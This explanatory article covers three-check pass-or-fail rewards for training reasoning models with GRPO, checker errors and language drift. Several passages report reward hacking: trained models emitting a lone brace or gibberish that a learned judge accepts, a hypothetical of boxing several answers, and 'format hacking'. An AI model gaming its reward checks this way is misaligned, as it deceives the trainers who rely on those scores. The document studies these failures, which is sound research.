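# Pass-or-fail rewards that check format, answer and language in training reasoning models, and how they fail

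## What is a pass-or-fail reward built from three checks?

A pass-or-fail reward built from three checks scores a reasoning model's responses during training. A program checks whether each response follows the required format, gives the correct final answer, and is in the language of the question. A response earns 1 if it passes all three checks and 0 otherwise.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, and on a hard problem it can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successes of the training method behind reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company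 DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a score called the reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Each attempt, usually called a rollout, is one complete response, including both the trace and the answer. Lambert summarizes the procedure as a loop in which the trainer samples several answers to several questions, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and then returns to the same questions. A training run may pass over the same data hundreds or thousands of times, so even a small quirk in the reward has many chances to shape the model.

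### Why use a program instead of a learned judge?

Anything that takes in a response and returns a number can supply the reward. In the older approach, the number comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences to score responses. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response against a rule or a known answer, without a human or learned judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to say "ground truth rewards". The terms differ slightly because a programming task may have many correct solutions and no single stored answer, but a program can still test each solution.

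Mathematics suits this approach. The sum of all primes below 20 is 77, so one comparison shows whether the model answered correctly. Lambert contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost, where there is no value to compare with and the score has to reflect clarity, completeness and helpfulness.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by program wherever possible. A program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute. Trainers know exactly what it computes, so they can work out what the reward pushes the model towards. The guide also cites the risk of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the intended task. A learned judge only approximates quality, and a model in training can find where the approximation is wrong.

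Experiments support that last argument. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek's researchers kept learned reward models out of the reasoning part of training because they had seen models hack them in large runs. They did use a learned judge of helpfulness for general questions, and they show a run in which the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest benchmark, fell.

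*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies the same choice in mathematics. When the rule-based checkers it tested accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time, but the checkers also rejected many correct answers in unfamiliar notation. Having a small off-the-shelf language model re-examine the rejected answers raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3. However, some judges specially trained for the job did better on static tests but were easier to hack during reinforcement learning. In separate probes, simple patterns such as empty characters or garbled text got past every judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

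The case for rule-based checking also weakens as answers become harder to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based checker becomes highly important when the training data is difficult to verify. Whole numbers, such as a count of divisors, are among the easiest answers to verify.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A reward does nothing until an algorithm uses it to change the model. Much of the work on reasoning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It amounts to grading on a curve. For each question the model writes a group of G rollouts, the program gives each one a reward, and the algorithm computes an advantage for every rollout:

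advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above its group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so the algorithm does not single out the line where the reasoning went wrong.

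A limit on each update keeps the steps small. In *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, a page of a Hugging Face course, Yamani gives the example of a good response whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The ratio of new to old is 1.4, but a typical limit of 20% caps it at 1.2 in the formula, so there is no incentive to raise the probability further in the same update.

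Using the group average as a baseline takes less computation than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a response will do, while GRPO gets its baseline from the other rollouts. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question for R1, and *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), a large study of multilingual training, used 8.

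The drawback is that a reward counts only in comparison with the others in its group. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, whether 1 or 0, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero and so is every advantage. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, because the standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which is 0.00000001 in Yamani's code.) Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, and that penalty still acts on such a group. Dobler and colleagues leave the penalty out, as many teams now do, so a group with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update.

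### Three checks and a single bit

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, define the three-check reward in its plainest form. They wanted models to solve mathematics problems in languages other than English and to reason in those languages too, and the reward is one part of their training method, LANG. It consists of three yes-or-no results:

- **Language** is 1 if both the reasoning trace and the final answer are in the language of the question, and 0 otherwise. A language detector, a program that labels a text with its most probable language, makes the call.
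- **Format** is 1 if the response encloses its reasoning in a pair of thinking tags and gives the final answer inside a box, using the LaTeX command that draws a frame around a result. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Accuracy** is 1 if the answer that the program extracts matches the known answer under a rule-based checker, and 0 otherwise.

The reward for a response o joins them with "and":

R(o) = 1 if language = 1 and format = 1 and accuracy = 1; otherwise R(o) = 0

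A pass-or-fail reward built from three checks could be called a conjunctive reward, because logicians call a statement joined by "and" a conjunction. The language check tests for language consistency.

All-or-nothing scoring is already common in programming tasks, where a solution often earns 1 only if it passes every test. Those tests all check whether the code works, while Fan and colleagues' reward combines checks on three different things: whether a program can find the answer, whether the answer is right, and whether someone who asked in Korean can follow the working. The reward is also similar to the team's main measure of success, which counts a response as correct only if the answer is right and the entire response is in the language of the question.

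Fan and colleagues illustrate their problem with a Korean question that asks how many positive divisors 196 has. The answer is 9, because 196 = 2² × 7² and a divisor can contain each of the factors 2 and 7 zero, one or two times, which gives 3 × 3 combinations. To see what the single bit does, suppose a model writes four responses to this question. Response A is in Korean, well formed and correct. B is correct but reasons in English. C is in Korean and well formed, but its answer is wrong. D is in Korean and reaches 9, but leaves out the required box.

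| Response | In Korean throughout? | Required format? | Reaches 9? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | no, reasons in English | yes | yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | yes | yes | no | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | yes | no, omits the box | yes | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Response A therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and the others have −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, notes that the estimate depends on the convention used for the standard deviation. Yamani's code divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the variance, which for these four rewards would give +1.5 and −0.5. This changes the size of the step but not the ranking.

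B, C and D all get an advantage of −0.58, although one has sound mathematics in the wrong language, one has bad mathematics, and one lacks a box. The advantage doesn't show which check failed. Because it applies to the whole response, training makes B's correct factorisation less likely, as well as the English around it.

A single pass-or-fail reward can teach all three properties because each response is compared with the others in its group. Responses with a desired property can have a positive total advantage even though the reward doesn't score the properties separately. Here, the three responses written entirely in Korean (A, C and D) have advantages that add up to about +0.58, while the one with English reasoning has −0.58. The three that reach 9 (A, B and D) also add up to about +0.58, while the one with the wrong answer has −0.58. The same pattern holds for boxing the answer. This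 is only a rough picture, since a real update does not split neatly into "Korean", "correct" and "boxed".

The model can learn from this group only because of response A. If it had written a second copy of B instead, all four rewards would be 0, and so would all four advantages. The model would then learn nothing from the group, even though two responses had solved the problem and failed only because they were in English.

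The formula also gives rare successes more weight. If a share p of the group passes, each passing response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). With one pass in 16 rollouts, that advantage is about +3.87. With 15 passes in 16, it is about +0.26, and the single failure gets −3.87. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. A conjunctive reward will often be hard to earn early in training, so the first few full passes strongly influence the model's updates.

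### Where the three checks came from

Rewarding a language model for correct answers predates o1 and R1. Lambert traces the idea through research projects from 2022 and 2023 such as STaR, the "self-taught reasoner". DeepSeek developed the combination of this reward with format and language checks.

The company's first experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate worked examples. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The format score required the model to put its reasoning between tags, so that researchers could separate it from the answer. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But it also mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, which neither part of the reward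 discouraged. DeepSeek suggests this may be because the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text.

For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a language reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the target language. DeepSeek found that this kept the language stable but slightly reduced performance. Because the language reward was added to the accuracy and format rewards, a response like B could still earn credit for accuracy and format even if it lost credit for language.

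Later multilingual work made the language term stricter. *Think Natively* (2025) replaced the sliding scale with a score of 0 if the trace and answer are both in the language of the question, and −1 otherwise. In February 2026, *R3S* (2026) introduced a reward that was almost pass-or-fail. It counts a correct answer only if the response also passes the format check, the language check and a test for degenerate repetition. A wrong answer that passes those tests still receives a small reward, so response C would have received one. Fan and colleagues' version, from May 2026, gives response C zero.

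The single pass-or-fail reward has not become the standard. In August 2026 Dobler and colleagues used a reward for correctness, with extra credit for format and language given only when the answer was right. In their early trials with low-resource languages, which have comparatively little text to learn from, training had collapsed or the model had overfit to the format reward, and this arrangement avoided both problems. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (November 2026) describes a medical system, CURE-Med, that adds the three scores with weights of 0.65 for correctness, 0.30 for language and 0.05 for format.

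## How are format and the final answer checked, and where do those checks err?

The format check comes first. It confirms that the response separates its reasoning from its answer, so that the answer check can find the answer and read it alone. Both checks are short pieces of code. Models learn to pass the format check within a few training steps. The answer check almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects a fair number of right ones.

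### Finding the tags and the box

A format check is usually a regular expression, a pattern that defines which strings match. For a reward like Fan and colleagues', the pattern is roughly an opening thinking tag, any text, a closing thinking tag, any text, and then a non-empty box.

The errors a format check catches depend on how strictly the programmer writes it. A loose version tests only whether each tag and a box appear somewhere in the response. A strict version requires each tag exactly once, in the right order, with exactly one box after the closing tag.

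| Response | Loose check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Tags in order, then one box | pass | pass |
| No closing tag | fail | fail |
| Closing tag before opening tag | pass | fail |
| Two separate thinking blocks, then one box | pass | fail |
| Box inside the reasoning, none after it | pass | fail |
| Two boxes with different answers after the reasoning | pass | fail |

A missing closing tag often means that the response hit the length limit mid-reasoning, so the format check also penalizes responses that run too long. Some trainers put the opening tag in the prompt, so the response starts just after it. A pattern that requires the opening tag in the response would then fail every rollout.

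Extracting the answer from the box can also go wrong. If the answer is `\boxed{\frac{3}{2}}`, a simple pattern that reads up to the first closing brace extracts only `\frac{3`. A pattern that reads up to the last closing brace in the response may include a paragraph of text after the box. A reliable extractor counts opening and closing braces until they balance.

Some checks also look at what the box contains. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, used SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to check that the contents were valid mathematics. Their check accepts 1, 3/2 or x² + 12y = 1 and rejects an empty box or "x +* 2". It doesn't use the known answer, so on the earlier question about the divisors of 196, it would accept 8 as well as 9.

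### Why models learn the format first

The format rule is the same for every question, so a model can follow it even on problems it cannot solve. Some models already follow the rule most of the time before training. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before any reinforcement learning, 87.3% of its responses had the right format and 61.7% had the right answer. If every response had an independent 87.3% chance of passing the format check, about two-thirds of groups of eight responses would contain both passes and failures, so GRPO could compare them from the first step.

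Rewarding only correct answers also teaches the format, because an answer outside the box counts as wrong. Training on correctness alone raised the model's format accuracy to 95.0%, close to the 96.3% reached by training on format alone.

Training on format alone also raised the model's mathematics scores. In their main experiment, Xin and colleagues ran GRPO on 17,000 problems, once with a reward for the right answer and once with a reward for any validly formatted answer. The two runs improved almost in parallel for about 15 steps, which accounted for over 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run barely improved, even after 100 steps, as expected from the GRPO formula. Once nearly every response has a valid box, the responses in nearly every group get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model can't learn from them.

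The team repeated the comparison on other models. The scores below are averages over MATH-500 and two sets of American competition problems. The last column is the gain from format-only training divided by the gain from training on correct answers.

| Starting model | Before | Format only | Correct answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
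| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |

Format accounts for most of the effect in the Qwen models and much less of it in some others. The model in the last row was built for mathematics, so its score of 0.3 more likely means that the grader could hardly ever parse its answers than that the model couldn't solve any problems.

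Xin and colleagues conclude that the training brings out ability the model already has. Their best evidence comes from giving each version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B 64 attempts per problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. On MATH-500, the untrained model and the format-only model both solved 94.0%, and the model trained on correct answers solved 94.4%. On the 2024 AIME, they solved 63.3%, 66.7% and 73.3%, in the same order. Training on correct answers may therefore teach the model something more, though the AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

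They then added a score for length, which rises until a response fills half the available space and falls after that. With x as the fraction of the space used:

length score = 1 − (1 − 2x)² if x ≤ 0.5; otherwise 1 − 2(2x − 1)²

One reward scores format and length without using known answers. A response of ideal length scores 1 for length, and one that uses all the available space scores −1. A badly formatted response can't earn a positive total. Training with this reward took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 56.8, compared with 53.0 for training on correct answers. The lead is fragile because solving two more AIME problems accounts for more than half of it.

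### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with different rewards, including some with no useful connection to correctness, and measured its gain on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points. The first version of the paper reports that rewarding incorrect answers added 24.1 points, rewarding responses at random 21.4, and rewarding format alone 13.8. Random rewards added more than the format reward, so the format reward can't be capturing everything that drives these gains.

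*Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement from random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities by amounts that cancel on average, but the limit doesn't affect all tokens equally. With a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, while a token at 0.9 never reaches the cap because a 20% rise would take it past 1. Training can therefore strengthen behaviors the model already has, and in Qwen some of those behaviors happen to help with mathematics.

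Later papers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect to the model's accuracy rather than to clipping, arguing that a stronger model writes fewer wrong responses, so fewer of them receive a reward by chance. Xin and colleagues switched clipping off completely and still averaged 55.0 with their format-and-length reward, although that reward isn't random.

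Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to memorised benchmark problems, and finds that only correct rewards helped consistently on a clean benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) trained three models on incorrect rewards, and Qwen3-8B improved substantially on the benchmarks while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not, which is also consistent with memorisation.

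The baselines are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardised evaluations of the same models, and argued that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without training. Xin and colleagues report two MATH-500 scores for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 50.8% in one table, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and 61.7% in another, where it samples with some randomness. This 11-point gap is almost as large as the entire gain from Shao and colleagues' format reward.

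However, memorisation can't explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and trained copies of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its development. With random rewards, a copy from the end of the main training phase gained 4.3 points on average, while a slightly later copy, which had also trained on some more carefully chosen data, gained 26.8. Four of the second copy's eight runs produced most of that gain, and the effect appeared and disappeared in later copies, with average changes between −11.8 and +26.8 points.

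In a second experiment, more relevant to format, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after a row of four hash signs. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Since the model had no problems to solve and no informative reward, it must have improved by practising the kind of response requested in the instruction. Mao and colleagues allow that it may have learned only a better way of producing answers.

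When a reward checks format, answer and language, a rise in benchmark scores, particularly in the first few training steps, is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned any mathematics from the answer check.

### From a boxed string to a verdict

The answer check has to decide whether two strings mean the same thing. Suppose the known answer is 3m/2 − 1 and the response ends with `\boxed{\dfrac{3m-2}{2}}`. A thorough checker goes through four steps:

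1. It extracts the contents of the box.
2. It normalises both strings, for example by deleting spaces and replacing `\dfrac` with `\frac`, which differs only in print size.
3. It compares the strings. Here they still differ.
4. It parses both into algebraic expressions and subtracts one from the other. The difference, (3m/2 − 1) − (3m − 2)/2, simplifies to 0, so the answers match.

Not every checker gets to the fourth step. Huang and colleagues compared three popular checkers. The one in verl, a training framework, mostly matches strings. The Qwen-Math checker and Hugging Face's Math-Verify can also interpret LaTeX, so they recognise more equivalent forms.

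Even these miss many. The first two rows below come from Huang and colleagues, and the rest from the catalogue of rejected answers in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Known answer | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| π/4 | 45° | radians or degrees |
| C(n, 4) | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | a symbol or its expansion |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | interval or inequality |
| 3.14 | 3,14 | decimal point or comma |
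| Any odd number of participants | odd | wording |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | exact or rounded |

A human marker would accept most of these, but might well reject the last if the question asked for an exact value. The count of false negatives (good responses that a check rejects) therefore depends on how lenient the person counting is.

In multilingual training, a correct answer could lose its reward because it uses a decimal comma, as is normal in German and Spanish. A correct boxed answer written in words could also be marked wrong if it is in another language and the known answer is in English. Xu and colleagues found that natural language in either the model's answer or the known answer was the most common cause of false negatives in their data. They did not test pairs of answers in different languages, so the multilingual version of this problem is plausible but not yet shown.

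### How often do checkers reject right answers?

Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each one right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses, some of which answered science questions. The table gives each checker's recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) on responses from one strong reasoning model. The last column comes from a separate test on general science questions.

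| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Math-Verify rejects about one correct answer in 20 on the easier sets, one in eight on Skywork-OR1, and more than half on science questions. It also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because they solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms. A reward that requires passing all three checks rejects more good responses still, since an error in any one check is enough to fail them.

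For *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. Their checker, Prime Verifier, rejected 226,000 well-formed responses, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of those (38.5%) were correct. That is less than 9% of all the responses and implies a recall of about 0.90 at best, close to Huang and colleagues' figures. The abstract's figure of over 38% is presented as a share of responses in general, but it covers only the rejected ones.

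A false negative does more harm in GRPO than its frequency suggests. For the problem whose answer is π/4, suppose one response in a group of four gives π/4, one gives 45°, and two are wrong. Accurate grading produces rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the checker rejects 45°, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training then makes the correct response in degrees less likely, along with the two wrong ones. If no response had given π/4, every reward and advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

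Xu and colleagues saw this second effect early in training on 5,000 hard questions. Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50% of the questions, while the language-model graders found none for only 35%. So on about 15% of the questions, the model had answered correctly at least once but received no reward for it. The gap narrowed later. One possible reason is that the model learns to use the notation the checker accepts, which would remove some false negatives while teaching notation instead of mathematics.

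They propose using a small language model to re-examine rejected answers, which adds 6% more computation. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 58.6% to 68.7% on the team's own benchmark of hard-to-verify answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average rose only from 49.5% to 49.7%. The team trained on questions known to produce false negatives, which favours their method, but they graded those three benchmarks with Prime Verifier itself, which could hide some of the improvement.

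A better checker helps most when answers are hard to verify, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found by training models with both rule-based and model-based checkers. Huang and colleagues' training runs partly support this. Adding a model-based second check gained 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and 3.6 on the science questions, where Math-Verify's recall was much lower.

Trainers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions with simple answers, but the model may then do worse on questions whose answers are hard to verify. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on simple-answer questions scored 53.0% on the hard-to-verify benchmark, while one trained on harder-to-check questions with the same checker scored 58.6%.

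### How a wrong answer gets through

False positives, the bad responses that a check accepts, are much rarer in rule-based checking. In Huang and colleagues' tests, at least 98% of the answers that these checkers accepted were correct, even on science questions. They can occur when normalisation removes something that matters. A checker that strips units will accept 18.8 for 18.8°, but also 3 minutes for 3 hours. The known answer may also be wrong, as Xu and colleagues found for three questions in their data, and then even a perfect comparison rewards the error. Finally, a correct answer may follow from bad reasoning, which no comparison of final answers can detect.

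A fourth route depends on the extractor. If a checker accepts a match with any box in the response, a model could box 7, 8 and 9 on the question about the divisors of 196 and earn full marks. Requiring exactly one box prevents this. Xin and colleagues did see responses with many boxes at the start of training, but they treated this as bad formatting. It disappeared within 15 steps, so nothing suggests that the model was boxing several answers to improve its chance of a match.

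Learned checkers have failed more severely. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to judge answers and used it to recheck answers that Math-Verify had rejected. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model in training had begun to answer with a single opening brace or long runs of gibberish, and the checker accepted both. Huang and colleagues observed this reward hacking during training as well as in staged attacks. Another checker, xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, showed no such gap between reward and accuracy.

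### Three scores of zero on GSM8K

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with ordinary learned reward models lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, from 31.99 to 0.00. This happened with all three reward models tested. The training data mixed mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. These runs were comparisons for the paper's own system, in which language-model agents choose or write a suitable reward for each question.

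The GSM8K grader marked every response wrong because it looked for four hash signs before the answer, as the GSM8K instructions required, and the responses had none. Feng and colleagues read the responses and found that the models now put every answer in a box, the format requested for a much harder set of competition problems. The models could still do math, as their scores on the competition problems rose from 19.8 to between 35.8 and 72.6.

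Feng and colleagues call this "format hacking". The label fits in that the reward models did not account for part of the instructions, and the trained models stopped following that part. But the evidence that they earned more reward by doing so is weak. Showing this would require evidence that the reward models scored boxed answers higher than answers after hash signs. Without it, the results also fit a simpler explanation, in which format did not affect the reward and the habit from one task spread to the other. These rewards also included no format check for the models to hack.

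The zeros come from a brittle evaluation check. Scoring the same responses again with an extractor that accepts both boxed answers and answers after hash signs would show how much arithmetic the models could still do. The strict grader is defensible if another program has to read the answer after the hash signs, because that program couldn't use a boxed answer.

Qwen3-8B mostly avoided the failure when trained with a rule-based reward that required an exact match on the number, scoring 95.30 on GSM8K. But the same kind of reward lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 60.50 to 42.38, so rule-based rewards don't reliably prevent the failure. A conjunctive reward with the right format check for each task would have given every boxed GSM8K response 0 during training. This would have pushed the models to keep the two formats separate, as long as some rollouts still used the hash signs and reached the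 right answer.

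## Why require the input language, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The format and answer checks let a program score a response. The language check is meant to keep the reasoning in a language the reader can follow. Without it, training on correct answers often moves the reasoning into another language, usually English. Keeping the reasoning in the user's language tends to lower accuracy. In the experiments below, the loss ranges from zero to about 15 percentage points, depending on the model, the language, the difficulty of the problems and the amount of training.

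### How rewarding answers changes the language

Language drift, a shift during training towards reasoning in another language, can happen even if the reward doesn't depend on language. It is enough for the model to solve more problems when it reasons in English than when it reasons in the language of the question.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a Korean question, six in Korean and two in English. Two of the Korean responses and both English ones are correct. If the reward depends only on the answer, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the English responses and −2 for the Korean ones, so training makes English reasoning more likely.

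In general, for a group that contains only these two languages:

total advantage of the English responses = (E × K / G) × (accuracy in English − accuracy in Korean) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here E and K are the numbers of English and Korean responses, and G is the size of the group. The push towards English grows with the accuracy gap, and there is no push if the model never responds in English. E × K is largest when the two languages are equally common, so early successes in English strengthen the push by making English responses more common in later groups.

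A pass-or-fail reward with a language check makes training favor Korean instead of English. If all eight responses are well formed, only the two correct Korean ones earn 1. The English responses' advantages then add up to about −1.15 and the Korean responses' to about +1.15.

### Drift in fifteen training runs

Park and colleagues (2025) observed this drift in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. They translated the GSM8K word problems into five languages and trained three small models on them with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They removed the formulas from each response and counted how many of the remaining words were in the target language, identifying them by their script.

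Their clearest case is Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, trained on Ukrainian problems. Between about steps 100 and 250, its reasoning shifted to English and its accuracy rose sharply. By the end of training, the model solved 70.9% of the Ukrainian test problems, up from 53.8%, but only 0.3% of its words were Ukrainian.

The table gives the share of words in the target language after each of the fifteen runs, with the accuracy gain in percentage points in brackets.

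| Language | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

In eight of the fifteen runs, the model still wrote more than 80% of its words in the target language, although Park and colleagues call the drift universal. OLMo, which was trained mostly on English text, drifted in every run. Llama switched to English only when the target language was Ukrainian, and Qwen only when it was Thai. A shortage of training text in a language may make drift more likely, but it can't explain why Llama and Qwen drifted in different languages. A model can also improve a lot without drifting, since Llama improved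 almost as much in Thai as in Ukrainian.

Harder training problems can cause language drift in a model that was stable before. Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on the Korean word problems. When the researchers added harder problems to the training data, that share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on a Korean version of MATH-500 was 46.7% instead of 27.1%. The formula predicts this if the model's advantage in English is larger on hard problems.

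Model size only partly protects against drifting out of the input language. With Chinese and Korean inputs, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model drifted almost completely into other languages, while the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 90% of its words in the input language.

The drifting models seem to have learned mainly how to use their English. Before training on Chinese problems, the larger OLMo model solved 35.8% of the test problems only when they were in English, and 46.4% in both languages. After training, those figures were 9.9% and 79.7%. This is an improvement for someone who wants a correct answer, but someone who reads only Chinese can't follow the working.

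### What it costs to stop the drift

Park and colleagues tried several ways to keep Llama-3.2-3B writing in Ukrainian. When they added Korean problems to the training data, the model still wrote almost no Ukrainian. The table compares the original run with four methods that worked, though each lowered accuracy somewhat.

| Training on Ukrainian GSM8K | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
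| Extra reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Fixed bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discard mostly English rollouts and sample again | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Less random sampling, no language reward | 65.6% | 81.2% |

The untrained model scored 53.8%, so the runs that stayed in Ukrainian kept about 50% to 70% of the original gain. The last row used a sampling temperature of 0.8 instead of 1.0, which makes unlikely choices rarer. The model presumably wrote in English less often, so there were fewer English successes to reinforce. The four methods differ so little that their ranking could easily change in a repeat.

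DeepSeek's own test suggests a smaller loss of accuracy. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, describes an ablation experiment. Researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1's responses and continued its training with and without the language reward.

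Language consistency gradually decayed without the language reward but held steady throughout training with it. The two runs had comparable scores on AIME, but the run with the reward scored slightly lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer output they can read.

The supplement gives these results only as curves, from one model. The drift was also mild, with consistency plotted on a scale from 0.86 to 1.00, whereas the share of Ukrainian in Llama's responses fell almost to zero. Correcting a small drift leaves less room for accuracy to fall, so this ablation is weak evidence of how much the language check would reduce accuracy in Ukrainian or Swahili.

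### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

Mathematics scores barely changed in DeepSeek's ablation. Researchers often cite the result as a sign that models reason better when they can mix languages, but it gives that idea little support in mathematics. Experiments that studied mixing directly provide better evidence, though their results appear to conflict.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. On Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, 77.4% of the model's responses switched language at least once, although only 4.3% of the tokens were in another language. Many switches were only a single term. For example, in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model wrote the English word "undefined", which is one token, while the Chinese equivalents are two tokens and more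 ambiguous.

The researchers then blocked English words, so that the model could reason only in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination. Even on these questions, the model tended to switch to English without the restriction.

Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a language switch would help. Using it to block harmful switches and force helpful ones raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the exam questions. The gains varied considerably between random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points.

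Blocking words is a crude test because a model about to write "undefined" has to use a less likely continuation instead, which may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the merits of Chinese. A model trained to reason entirely in Chinese might lose less accuracy.

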